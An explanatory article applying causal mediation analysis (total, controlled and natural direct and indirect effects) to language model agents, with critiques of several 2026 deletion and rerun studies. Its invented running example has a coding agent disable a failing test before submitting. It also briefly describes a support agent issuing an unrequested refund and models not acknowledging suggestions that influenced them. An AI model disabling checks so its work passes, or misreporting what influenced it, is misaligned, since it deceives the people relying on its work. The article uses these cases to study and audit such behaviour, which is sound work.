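# Direct and indirect effects of a context item on a language model agent

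## The item, the agent's later steps and the action

A language model agent is a program that uses a language model to work on a task over many rounds, with tools such as web search or a command line. The model works from the text it is given, called its context, which may include a user's instructions, documents, notes from earlier sessions and tool output. Any of these items can affect the agent's later actions in two ways. The model may read the item when it acts, or the item may already have changed the agent's earlier reasoning and tool calls, which the model also reads when it acts. Causal mediation analysis, a set of methods developed largely in psychology and epidemiology, makes a similar distinction between a cause's direct effect and its indirect effect, which passes through an intermediate variable called the mediator.

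The split between direct and indirect effects matters for undoing an item's influence, because deleting the item doesn't remove any influence that runs through the agent's own later steps. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had an agent choose between two nearly equivalent providers after a user had ruled one out and then withdrawn the objection. When they removed the objection from the context but kept the summaries and plans the agent had written since, the agent still avoided that provider in 80% of episodes, compared with 32% for an agent that had never seen the objection. The gap is wide, although the test was small (30 scenarios, each in two orders, in a study of models with seven or eight billion parameters).

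### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program assembles a prompt from instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as one to print a file's contents. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message.

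Codex sends the whole conversation with every request, so the server doesn't need to store the conversation between calls. Each new prompt begins with the old prompt, unaltered. According to Bolin, this saves computation, because the server can reuse earlier results only where the beginning of the prompt matches exactly. For the same reason, when a setting changes halfway through a task, Codex usually appends a message about the change instead of editing the earlier text. A note added to the context at the third tool call is therefore normally still there, word for word, at the fortieth.

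Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, write the same process as a formula. At time t the agent has a history H<sub>t</sub> = (o<sub>0</sub>, a<sub>0</sub>, o<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>1</sub>, …, o<sub>t</sub>), in which each o is something the agent received (a request, a tool result, a retrieved memory) and each a is something it produced (a line of reasoning, a tool call). The next output comes from a probability distribution that depends on all of H<sub>t</sub>. In one example, a customer service agent issues a refund when the customer has only asked where a late parcel is. They trace the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high scores. Two explanations are still possible. The model may have drawn on the memory when it issued the refund, or the memory may have influenced the agent's initial reasoning about the case, which then led to the refund.

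Qian and colleagues call every output an action. For a question about cause, it helps to keep the word for the one later output that somebody wants to explain, such as the refund. The steps are everything the run adds to the context between the item and that action, including reasoning, tool calls and tool results.

### One context, many runs

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token at random according to them. That token joins the context, and the model scores the next one. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give a toy example of a support agent with four possible next tokens, each standing for a move: look up the order (probability 0.637), escalate (0.202), ask a question (0.142) or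 deny the request (0.019). The agent would look up the order every time if the software always took the most likely token, but with random draws it escalates in about one run out of five. In those runs, it then sees different tool results and reasons about different things.

Repeated runs of an agent diverge quickly. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), repeated runs of the model Qwen3-32B on coding tasks first differed at token 9 in the median case. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software take the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, only moved the median to token 32. Two temperature-zero runs on a task from the Django web framework matched for 93 tokens, then followed different strategies and ended with opposite outcomes. Hydari and Iqbal attribute such variation to the serving system, where small numerical details and the mix of requests processed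 together can shift the scores slightly; live tools and changing web pages add more variation. They also point out that the random draws come from a deterministic generator. A run repeats exactly if the model, context, generator state and numerical conditions are the same, but managed services usually don't give users that much control.

A context fixes a distribution over runs, so comparing one run that had the item with one that lacked it gives very little evidence of the item's effect, because the two might have differed anyway. Claims about what an item does to an agent are therefore claims about probabilities over many runs. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes this point against studies that interpret a model's reasoning from a single sample, and most of its experiments draw 100 continuations from each point examined.

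### The causal diagram

Write A for the item, with A = 1 if it is present and A = 0 if it is absent or something neutral stands in its place. Write M for the mediator, which is the steps or some chosen part of them, and Y for the action. Three arrows connect them:

```
 A (item) ------> M (steps) ------> Y (action)
    |                                   ^
    |___________________________________|
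```

The item can change the agent's later steps, which can change the action, but it can also change the action directly, even if the steps stay the same. The same pattern appears throughout medicine and social science. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) describes a classic example, a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which increases the risk of thrombosis. The pill would therefore raise the risk directly and lower it by preventing pregnancy, and a figure for its overall effect would not show either effect separately.

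The long arrow from A to Y exists in an agent because the item usually stays in the context. When the model computes the scores for a token, it can draw on every earlier token in that context, including the note from forty tool calls ago. The item can therefore affect the action directly even if all the later steps are copied exactly. The arrow represents only a possible influence. A model may well not use an old note, and whether it does has to be tested.

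There is a regular exception. Once a conversation grows past a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing the full list of messages with a shorter one meant to represent what has happened so far. If the note does not survive compaction, the model can no longer read it, and whatever influence it still has must come through the shortened record, which is itself one of the agent's steps. (In Codex that record includes an encrypted entry, so an outside observer cannot check what it retains.)

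The direction of the arrows is easier to defend for an agent than in most fields, because an agent's log records the order of events. In *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2020) list as a minimal requirement that the cause come before the mediator and the mediator before the outcome, and they report that reviews keep finding published studies that fail it. The researcher must still choose how many of the agent's steps to include in M. A direct effect is always relative to that choice, since if M covers only some of the steps, influence that reaches Y through the others counts as direct.

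### An invented example, and the notation

Suppose a coding agent is fixing a bug, and one test in the project keeps failing. The agent opens a file and finds a note saying that this test is flaky, meaning that it sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the code. The example and its numbers are made up.

Here A = 1 if the file contains the note, and A = 0 if the same file lacks it. M = 1 if the agent reruns the test and writes "flaky" in its own notes, and M = 0 otherwise. Y = 1 if the agent submits its work with the test disabled. M = 1 can also occur without the note, when the agent sees the test fail and infers that the test may be unreliable, but this is less common.

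| | P(M = 1) | P(Y = 1) if M = 1 | P(Y = 1) if M = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note present (A = 1) | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Note absent (A = 0) | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

The table shows an effect for each of the three arrows. The note makes the agent much more likely to write "flaky". Writing "flaky" makes the agent more likely to disable the test, whether or not the note is present. Among runs with the same M, the note also raises the chance that the agent disables the test. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that nothing else in the steps affects Y, and that the probabilities of Y are the same whether the agent produced the steps that determine M itself or an experimenter inserted them.

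Potential outcomes are the standard notation for such questions. They describe what would happen in one case under conditions that may or may not occur. M(a) is the value M would take in a given run if A were set to a, so M(1) is what the agent would write with the note present and M(0) is what it would write without it. Y(a, m) is the action the agent would take if the item were set to a and the steps to m. Y(a) is the action it would take if only the item were set and the steps were left to develop on their own, so Y(a) = Y(a, M(a)).

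Suppose that in one run the note was present, and the agent wrote "flaky" and then disabled the test. From that run we observe M(1) = 1 and Y(1) = Y(1, 1) = 1. We do not observe M(0) (the steps the agent would have taken without the note), Y(0) (how the run would then have ended) or Y(1, 0). Nguyen and colleagues state the general rule, which statisticians call the fundamental problem of causal inference: we can observe at most one of the potential outcomes for any individual. Here the individual is a run, rather than a patient as in their field.

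An experimenter who decides which runs get the note can, however, estimate averages by starting a thousand runs with it and a thousand without, as in a randomised trial. The share of runs with a "flaky" entry in each group estimates P(M(1) = 1) = 0.7 and P(M(0) = 1) = 0.1. The entries for Y in the table have the same form. For example, P(Y(0, 1) = 1) = 0.40 is the chance that the agent disables a test when the note is absent and the agent's notes contain the word "flaky".

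In this notation, a direct effect compares values of Y for which a differs and m is the same. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of the work of the epidemiologist who introduced several of these ideas, observes that all the competing definitions concern whether the outcome would have differed had the cause differed while the intermediate variable "remained unchanged". The definitions differ in what they mean by "unchanged".

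### Reruns and splices

Researchers can measure these quantities with two operations on an agent's context. The operations are easy to confuse because both can begin with deleting the same sentence.

A rerun changes the context at one point and lets the agent generate everything after that point afresh. In *Bridge Evidence* (2026), for example, a search agent receives a ranked list of ten documents, the researchers delete one, and the agent continues with the other nine. Everything before the deletion comes from the original run's log, but afterwards the agent may write different queries, retrieve different documents and reach a different answer. The rerun can therefore remove both the item's influence through the later steps and its influence that bypasses them, and the outcome is a draw of Y(0).

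A splice places steps generated in one context into another context and lets the agent continue from there. Macar and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions. They gave a model a question with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B, and kept a piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut the reasoning off after its first sentence, its second and so on, pasted each fragment under the same question with no hint, and drew 100 continuations. Across 40 questions, the share of hinted answers rose, mostly gradually, as the fragment grew longer. Reasoning written under the hint therefore still made the hinted answer more likely after the hint was removed. The size of this effect needs some caution because they had picked reasoning that ended in the hinted answer, and a long enough fragment of any reasoning that leads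 to B will make B more likely, whatever prompted it.

In the invented example, the two operations give very different results for a run in which the agent has read the note and written "flaky". If the experimenter deletes the note and reruns the agent from where the note was, the agent writes "flaky" again only one time in ten, and the chance of a disabled test falls to 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.058. If the experimenter deletes the note but keeps the agent's later steps, the chance is 0.40. The second procedure is a splice, even though no text has been moved, because steps that the agent wrote with the note in view are now in a context without it.

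Researchers can create this second kind of splice unintentionally. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026), a study of how long an agent's plan stays active in the model, compared histories that included the original plan with histories that had it removed, replaying the agent's later turns word for word in both. But reasoning models restate parts of the plan as they work, so the stripped histories still contained parts of it in the agent's own words, which can shrink the measured difference between the conditions. Yao and colleagues had the same problem when they deleted the user's objection but kept the agent's summaries. To fix this, they restored the agent to its state just before the objection, left the objection out and regenerated the later steps. The rate of avoidance fell from 80% to 32%, the level of an agent that had never seen the objection.

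## Total, controlled and natural effects

Adding the note about the flaky test to the project file makes the agent more likely to disable the test. How much more likely depends on the steps the agent takes between reading the note and deciding whether to disable the test. These steps may be free to change in response to the note, an experimenter may fix them to a stated record, or they may stay as they would have been without the note.

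### The total effect

The total effect lets everything after the item change:

TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

E stands for the average over runs, and the average of Y is the chance that the agent disables the test. With the note in the file, that chance is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.59. Without the note it is 0.058, as before, so the total effect is the difference, 0.532.

Measuring the total effect doesn't require deciding which steps count as the mediator, but it gives no information about the route. In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may strengthen or weaken the drug. The total effect is how much good the drug does given patients' current aspirin habits. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin needs to know how well the drug works with and without it.

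### Controlled direct effects

The controlled direct effect supplies that comparison. The experimenter fixes the steps to the same record m in every run and compares runs with and without the item:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

If the agent's notes don't contain "flaky", the note in the file raises the chance of a disabled test from 0.02 to 0.10, so CDE(0) = 0.08. If the agent's notes do contain "flaky", the note in the file raises that chance from 0.40 to 0.80, so CDE(1) = 0.40. Both values are correct, although the second is five times the first. M has only two values in this example, but a real agent's steps are a long text, and each possible text has its own controlled direct effect.

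Controlled effects are popular because someone could in principle run the experiment that defines them. The experimenter doesn't need to know what the agent would have done if left alone. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, contrasts controlled effects with natural effects, which no experiment tests directly.

Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect does not generally give the indirect effect. In the example, subtraction gives 0.532 − 0.08 = 0.452 or 0.532 − 0.40 = 0.132, depending on the record, but neither figure measures influence through the steps. Suppose the note had no influence on the steps, so that the agent wrote "flaky" in 10% of runs with or without it, and the rest of the table stayed the same. The chance of a disabled test with the note would then be 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.17, and the total effect would be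 0.112, all of it direct. Subtraction would still give 0.032 or −0.288, although the indirect effect would be zero.

Kaufman, MacLehose and Kaufman (2004) showed in *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* that a routine method in epidemiology can fail even when no hidden common cause distorts any of the estimates. Researchers would estimate an exposure's effect with and without adjustment for an intermediate variable, and treat the difference as the part of the effect that passed through the intermediate. This method is reliable only if the exposure and the intermediate do not interact in any individual.

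One of the response types they list shows how the error arises. For the coding agent, this would be a run in which it never writes "flaky", but either the note or a "flaky" entry would be enough to make it disable the test. The note changes the action without changing the steps, so its influence is entirely direct. But if an experimenter inserts a "flaky" entry, the agent disables the test with or without the note, so the controlled direct effect is zero. If we subtract that zero from the total effect, the run's whole effect is counted as indirect.

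There is no "controlled indirect effect". Fixing the steps blocks the indirect route and leaves the direct route open. As Pearl points out, an experimenter can't do the reverse, because the direct route has no variable on it to fix. Keeping the note constant and switching the steps from M = 0 to M = 1 would raise the chance of a disabled test by 0.70 with the note present and by 0.38 with it absent. These are the effects of the agent writing "flaky" for whatever reason, and they don't account for how often the note leads it to do so.

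### Natural effects

Natural effects don't impose one record on every run. Each run keeps the steps it would have had under one of the two conditions. The natural direct effect is the change when the item is added but the steps are those the same run would have had without it:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The natural indirect effect holds the item present and switches the steps from those without it to those with it:

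NIE = E[Y(1, M(1))] − E[Y(1, M(0))]

Since Y(a) = Y(a, M(a)), the first expression ends in E[Y(0)] and the second begins with E[Y(1)]. Adding the two cancels the middle term and leaves the total effect.

Natural and controlled direct effects can differ. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a drug, and the drug helps only if taken with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug is zero because it holds aspirin at its untreated level, which is none, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin held fixed as taken is not zero. The agent equivalent is a run in which the agent writes "flaky" only if the note is there, and disables the test only if both the note and its own "flaky" entry are in the context.

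Y(1, M(0)) combines the action with the note and the steps without it, so no run ever displays it. The averages below come from the mediation formula:

E[Y(a, M(a′))] = Σ<sub>m</sub> E[Y(a, m)] × P(M(a′) = m)

For each possible value of the steps, the formula takes the chance of the action under a and weights it by how often those steps occur under a′. The formula depends on an assumption that no experiment can test, and researchers disagree about when to accept that assumption. We discuss this disagreement later and take the formula as given for the figures here.

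E[Y(1, M(0))] is the average chance of a disabled test with the note present, weighted by how often the agent writes "flaky" without the note: 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.17. E[Y(0, M(1))] uses the chances without the note and the weights with it: 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.286. These two values and the two ordinary averages fill a table.

| Average of Y | Steps as they would be without the note | Steps as they would be with the note |
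|---|---|---|
| Note absent when the agent acts | 0.058 | 0.286 |
| Note present when the agent acts | 0.170 | 0.590 |

The total effect is the difference between the top left and bottom right cells, 0.59 − 0.058 = 0.532. It splits into a direct and an indirect effect in two ways, depending on whether the note or the steps change first. Adding the note first gives a direct effect of 0.17 − 0.058 = 0.112 and an indirect effect of 0.59 − 0.17 = 0.42. Switching the steps first gives an indirect effect of 0.286 − 0.058 = 0.228 and a direct effect of 0.59 − 0.286 = 0.304.

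The names for these four numbers come from the epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland. An effect is "pure" if the other route is in its no-item state and "total" if that route is in its with-item state.

| | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note first, then steps | 0.112 (pure) | 0.420 (total) | 0.532 |
| Steps first, then note | 0.304 (total) | 0.228 (pure) | 0.532 |

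Despite its name, a "total direct effect" is therefore only one part of the total effect. The word "natural" is more confusing because papers use it differently. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, uses "natural indirect effect" for the pure version, which is 0.228 in the example, while Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, use it for the total version, which is 0.42. Two papers could correctly analyse the same runs and still report indirect effects that differ by almost a factor of two.

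Steen and Vansteelandt's direct and indirect effects always combine into the total effect, for ratios as well as differences. The note makes a disabled test about 10.2 times as likely, which is the product of a direct ratio of 2.93 (0.17 / 0.058) and an indirect ratio of 3.47 (0.59 / 0.17). Pearl objects that an indirect effect calculated as the remainder has a different starting point from the direct effect, which makes the two hard to compare. His own direct and indirect effects both start from the no-item state, but they are 0.112 and 0.228, which add up to 0.340 rather than the total effect of 0.532 (0.59 − 0.058).

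The natural direct effects are also averages of the controlled ones. Without the note, 90% of runs have M = 0 and 10% have M = 1, so the average is 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.112. With the note, 30% have M = 0 and 70% have M = 1, so the average is 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.304. The second average is larger because the note has a larger direct effect when the agent has written "flaky", and the agent writes it more often with the note in the file.

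### Interaction between the note and the steps

The two direct effects differ by 0.192, and so do the two indirect effects. The difference comes from interaction, meaning that the note and the steps together do more than the sum of what each does alone. The chance of a disabled test is 0.02 with neither the note nor a "flaky" entry. The note alone adds 0.08 and a "flaky" entry alone adds 0.38, so if the two effects added up, the chance with both present would be 0.48. It is 0.80, an excess of 0.32. The note raises the chance that the agent writes "flaky" by 0.6, so it brings about this excess in an additional 60% of runs, which gives the difference of 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.192.

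This part requires both routes at once, so arithmetic alone can't assign it to either. The total indirect effect includes it in one decomposition, and the total direct effect includes it in the other. If the chance with both present really were 0.48, the total effect would be 0.308, and both decompositions would divide it into a direct effect of 0.08 and an indirect effect of 0.228. Subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total would then also give the indirect effect. In *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, Nabi and Benkeser (2026) give the general rule that the two decompositions agree, part by part, when there is no interaction on the additive scale. The scale matters because someone who compared ratios in the example would find that the note has less effect in combination with the entry. The note multiplies the chance of a disabled test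 by five when the agent hasn't written "flaky" and by only two when it has.

The interaction can account for the entire effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates a protein and then needs that protein to attack the disease. Neither the drug nor the active protein works without the other, so the pure direct and pure indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works.

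In *A unification of mediation and interaction*, VanderWeele (2014) avoids the choice by dividing the total effect into four parts, with separate parts for interaction. The total effect in the running example divides as follows.

| Part | What it covers in the example | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect at M = 0 | The note's effect when the agent has not written "flaky" | 0.080 |
| Reference interaction | The excess in runs where the agent would have written "flaky" anyway (0.32 × 0.1) | 0.032 |
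| Mediated interaction | The excess due to "flaky" entries that the note brings about (0.32 × 0.6) | 0.192 |
| Pure indirect effect | The effect those same entries would have had with the note gone (0.38 × 0.6) | 0.228 |

The first two parts make up the pure direct effect of 0.112, and the last two make up the total indirect effect of 0.42. Moving the mediated interaction from the second pair to the first gives the other decomposition. The four-way table is the most complete breakdown, but it still depends on which record serves as the starting point. M = 0 is an obvious choice when M is a single notebook entry, but no choice is as obvious when M is forty tool calls.

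### From path analysis to natural effects

The oldest method for separating direct and indirect effects is path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s and 1930s. It assumes linear relationships, written here as M = αA + noise and Y = βA + γM + noise. The direct effect is β, the indirect effect is the product αγ, and the total effect is β + αγ. Because the equations include no interaction between A and M, the controlled direct effect is β for every record, and all the definitions in this section agree.

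In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised a simple procedure based on the same equations. The researcher regresses the outcome on the cause, then on both the cause and the mediator. The drop in the cause's coefficient is the mediated effect. Kenny and Charles Judd had warned in 1981 that hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome distort the result. Pearl notes that the 1986 article left out this warning, and that most researchers in psychology and social science then ignored the problem.

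The invented agent has no hidden common causes, but the procedure still goes wrong. With equal numbers of runs with and without the note, the coefficient falls from 0.532 to 0.170, giving a mediated effect of 0.362. These figures match neither natural decomposition. If nine runs in ten had the note, the same regressions would give a direct effect of 0.121 and a mediated effect of 0.411 for the same agent. The estimates change because the regression averages the two controlled effects with weights that depend partly on the proportion of runs with the note.

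A modified product method works here. It multiplies the note's effect on the steps, 0.6, by the effect of writing "flaky" on the action. That second effect is 0.70 with the note present, which gives a total indirect effect of 0.42, and 0.38 with the note absent, which gives a pure indirect effect of 0.228. The linear method has only one γ, so it can't represent this difference.

*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) showed, without assuming linear relationships, that adjusting for the intermediate variable can bias the estimate of the direct effect. It also showed that researchers who randomise only the exposure cannot separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, even in a crossover trial, where each patient spends time both on and off the treatment. According to Pearl, researchers then neglected the natural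 effects for nine years because they seemed to have no empirical content. His 2001 paper revived them by showing when data could determine them and giving examples of decisions that depended on them. He chose the word "natural" because the mediator keeps its ordinary variation from one individual to another.

### Which effect an auditor needs

Suppose an auditor is investigating why agents keep disabling tests. If the proposed remedy is to strip such notes from files before an agent opens them, the total effect is the right quantity to use. The remedy would reduce the rate of disabling tests from 59% to 5.8%, whether the notes act directly or indirectly.

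A controlled direct effect is useful when someone other than the agent decides what the steps contain. Suppose a fresh session takes over the task from a written summary, and the operator must decide whether to pass on the original file note as well. Passing on the note raises the chance of a disabled test from 40% to 80% if the summary contains "flaky", and from 2% to 10% if it doesn't. The operator's decision doesn't depend on what the agent would have written for itself.

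Natural effects apply to remedies that block one route and leave the agent's other behaviour unchanged. In Pearl's example, a manufacturer wants to remove the headaches a drug causes and asks whether the drug would still work. Patients would still get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for them, so no single aspirin dose describes the result. Similarly, if an engineer stopped notes in files from affecting an agent's intermediate work, the agent would still sometimes conclude by itself that a test is flaky. The rate would fall from 59% to 17%, a drop equal to the total indirect effect.

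The opposite remedy hides the note from the model when it acts but leaves its earlier steps in place. Pearl discusses a comparable hiring rule that forbids employers to ask about an applicant's gender but does nothing about differences in qualifications that gender has already produced. For the agent, the rate would fall from 59% to 28.6%, a drop equal to the total direct effect of 0.304. The drops from the two remedies add up to 0.724, which is more than the note's entire effect. Either remedy alone removes the interaction, so adding the two drops counts it twice.

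The pure effects measure danger rather than repair: how much each route could add by itself, starting from an agent that has never seen the note. Having the note in view at the moment of action would add 0.112. The steps it leads to would add 0.228, even if the note itself were gone.

Auditors may also want a single percentage for how much of the note's influence ran through the agent's own work. Pearl shows that this can mean two things, using the example of a training programme that raises exam success by 46 percentage points, partly by getting students to do more homework. About 30% of the gain would disappear if the programme could not change homework, but the extra homework without the programme would produce less than 8% of the gain. For the note, the same two measures are 79% (0.42 / 0.532) and 43% (0.228 / 0.532). Auditors who report only one should say which it is, because the first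 could suggest that the agent's own notes account for nearly all of the problem, and the second that they account for less than half.

All of these figures are averages over many runs. A discrimination case concerns one employee, and Pearl quotes a ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if only the employee's race, sex or similar characteristic had been different. An auditor with a single log may want to ask the same question about the note. An average natural direct effect of 0.112 does not answer it, because runs that look identical in the log could have ended differently without the note.

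## Deleting an item from an agent's run: what the experiments measure

An auditor with the log of a single run can delete the note about the flaky test and let the agent continue. Researchers published several experiments of this kind in 2026. All of them remove or alter something in the context, but they differ in how they handle the agent's later steps, which determines the effect they estimate. The last column of the table gives the result each design would produce for the note in the invented example.

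| What the experimenter does | What stays fixed | What the comparison estimates | Result for the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the item and reruns the agent from that point | Everything before the item | Total effect on the action | 0.532 |
| Deletes the item and keeps every later step up to the action | All of the agent's steps | Controlled direct effect at the recorded steps | 0.40 if the record contains "flaky", 0.08 if it doesn't |
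| Changes the context at one decision and samples only the next output | Everything else before that decision | Effect on the next step | 0.60, if the next step is whether to write "flaky" |
| Varies the item and a second input independently | The rest of the context | Controlled effects of each input, and their interaction | The example has no second input |

The measured effect depends as much on where the agent restarts as on the deletion. Suppose the note enters the context at the fifth tool call, and the auditor deletes it but restarts the agent at the twentieth. Calls six to nineteen still come from a run that had the note. If the agent wrote "flaky" during those calls, the deletion can't undo that, and the comparison gives the controlled direct effect of 0.40. If the agent had not yet decided whether to write it, the comparison gives the total effect of 0.532. A real agent's steps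 influence the action in many small ways, so a late restart usually mixes the two designs, because the steps before the restart are fixed and the later ones can change.

### Rerunning the agent without the item

Measuring an item's effect requires reruns both with and without the item. Suppose the auditor picks a log because it ended with a disabled test, then deletes the note and reruns the agent a thousand times. The agent disables the test in 5.8% of these reruns, compared with 59% of runs that have the note, so the note's total effect is 53.2 percentage points. Comparing the reruns with the original log instead would give a drop of 94.2 points, from 100% to 5.8%. The extra 41 points come from choosing a log in which the agent happened to disable the test, and the rate would fall by that much even if the auditor reran the log with the note in place.

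Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, reran each case several times, although they studied single answers rather than agents. They gave a model a question and some outside information, such as a user's suggested answer, and recorded its reply. They then removed the suggestion and generated four new replies. If the original reply matched the suggestion and at most one of the new replies did, they labelled the suggestion influential. If three or four of the new replies matched it, they concluded that the model would have given that answer anyway. If two matched, they left the case unscored.

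The model reasons from scratch for each new reply, so this test measures the suggestion's total effect, including influence through the reasoning and influence that bypasses it. The test reduces that effect to a yes-or-no label for each question. With only four replies, the label can depend on chance. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer half the time without any suggestion. If its original reply matched the suggestion, the test would label the suggestion influential in 5 cases out of 16 and non-influential in another 5, and would leave 6 unscored.

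Asking the model whether it used the information is not a good substitute for deleting it. Zhou and colleagues found that nine of eleven frontier models acknowledged only 1–31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71% of those that had influenced it, but it also credited 65% of those that had made no difference.

### Deleting one document at a time

*Bridge Evidence* applies the rerun design to a search agent built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The agent answers each question by searching Wikipedia up to four times. Each search retrieves 50 paragraphs and shows the agent the ten that a ranking model scores highest. The researchers ran the agent on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, where an answer usually depends on facts from more than one article. For each document the agent read at each search, they deleted only that document and reran everything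 from that point. After dropping 74 runs that had finished in a single turn, they had 23,322 comparisons.

Each comparison gives three differences between the original run and the rerun:

- how well the final answer matches the correct one
- how much supporting evidence the agent's next query retrieves
- how many turns the agent takes

The researchers rescaled each difference to run from 0 to 1 and added the results. A document whose deletion changes nothing scores 1.4, and a higher score means deleting the document did harm overall.

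They compared this score with a document's static usefulness, the usual measure in retrieval research. The static score is how much a single document improves the answer of a model that has done no searching, compared with its answer with no document. The rank correlation between the two scores was practically zero (−0.026). The researchers call a document a "bridge" if it scores above 1.4 in the reruns but has no static usefulness. Bridges made up 35.7% of the documents. Another 1.1% were useful by both measures, 2.2% only by the static one, and 61.0% by neither.

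Their main illustration is a question about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who had passed bills to help with global warming. In its first search, the agent finds a passage naming Linda Lingle as the sixth governor. The passage doesn't mention her party, so a reader with only that passage couldn't answer the question. But the agent puts her name in its next query and retrieves a passage that gives her party. According to the researchers, the agent would not have known whose party to look up without the first passage.

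That is plausible, but the researchers use the same question to illustrate a redundant document. In that example, they write that the agent already read at the first step that Lingle was the first Republican governor since 1962. If both accounts describe the same search, another document would still have given the agent her name and party after the deletion.

#### A composite total effect

Every step after the deletion can change, so the rerun score is the sum of three total effects. Only one of these, the change in the final answer, is an effect on the action as defined here. The change in the next query is an effect on one of the agent's steps. It shows that a document altered the search, but not that this changed the answer.

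Adding the measures together also makes the label "bridge" quite broad. If deleting a document made the agent take one extra turn but left the next query and the final answer just as good, that document would score 1.6, well above the threshold. A document that turned a wrong answer into a perfect one, with the other measures unchanged, would score 1.9. The 35.7% therefore includes documents that only saved the agent some time.

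The agent's software doesn't show the agent the same document twice, but the researchers don't specify whether a deleted document can come back in a later search. If it can, some reruns measure the effect of finding a document late rather than never finding it.

#### Why the static score is not a direct effect

A document's static score is closest to a controlled direct effect with an empty record of steps, measured on a different system. It is not a natural direct effect, which would be measured on the agent itself, with the searches it would have made without the document. The static reader has made no searches and has no other documents. It also has different instructions, which tell it to use only the document and to reply "UNANSWERABLE" if the document isn't enough. The comparison with no document uses another prompt, without that instruction. The static score therefore can't show that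 the bridge documents act only through the agent's later searches.

The Lingle passage may have helped the agent by supplying a name for the next query. It may also have helped when the agent wrote its answer, because a later passage about Lingle's party only answers the question if the agent knows that she was the sixth governor. This second effect would be direct, but testing a reader without the later passages could never reveal it. To separate the two effects, the researchers could delete the Lingle passage and keep the later query and its results. If the agent still gave the right party, the passage would not be necessary after the search had succeeded.

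The static measure also varies little across documents. Only 3.3% of documents improved the reader's answer, while 36.9% scored above 1.4 in the reruns. If the two measures were independent, 35.6% of documents would still fall in the bridge category. The researchers note this and advise against treating the observed 35.7% as a separate finding from the near-zero correlation. When they replaced the static reader with scores from two standard ranking methods, 27.2% of documents fell in the bridge category, but they had to exclude 59% of the comparisons because the two methods disagreed.

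#### Missing reruns

The researchers ran the agent at temperature zero on identical hardware but acknowledge that this doesn't make a language model exactly reproducible. They report no reruns with nothing deleted, so they did not measure how often the score rises above 1.4 by chance. This control matters because temperature-zero runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* still diverged within a few dozen tokens, though with a different model and different tasks.

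If an agent answered half its questions correctly at random, whatever documents it read, the original run would be right and the rerun wrong in a quarter of comparisons. A quarter of the documents would therefore seem to have helped, and another quarter to have done harm, though none had any effect. An agent at temperature zero should vary much less, but nobody knows how much less this one varies.

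In *Bridge Evidence*, deleting a document improved the answer score by 0.02 on average and the next query's retrieval score by 0.05, and it added 0.13 turns. The mean composite score was 1.391, slightly below the point of no effect. Losses and gains from deletion nearly cancelled out, which could be because most of the differences were noise or because some documents really helped the agent and others misled it. Reruns with nothing deleted could help distinguish these explanations.

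The researchers expect the noise not to matter over tens of thousands of comparisons. That is reasonable for an average, where random errors cancel, but not for the share of documents above a threshold, because some documents with no effect will score above 1.4 however many documents there are. Noise also pulls a correlation towards zero, so the two scores may look more independent than they are because the rerun score is unreliable. All the reruns of a question also share one original run, so if the agent got lucky in that run, nearly every document in it will look useful.

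#### Names carried into the next query

The researchers also tested their explanation of how bridge documents work: a document supplies a name, and the agent then searches for it. They used software to identify the people, places and other entities in each document, and counted how often an entity's full name appeared in the agent's next query. Entities concentrated in documents that support the correct answer appeared 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for entities found only in other documents. Counting matches on a single word of the name raised the rates to 14.4% and 8.2%. The analysis covered 227,139 observations.

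This part of the study deletes nothing, so it is weaker evidence about cause. An entity already in the question, such as Hawaii, is likely to appear in both the supporting documents and the agent's queries, even if the agent takes nothing from the documents. The count as described does not exclude such entities. A better test would use the reruns to check whether a name disappears from the next query when the document that contained it is deleted.

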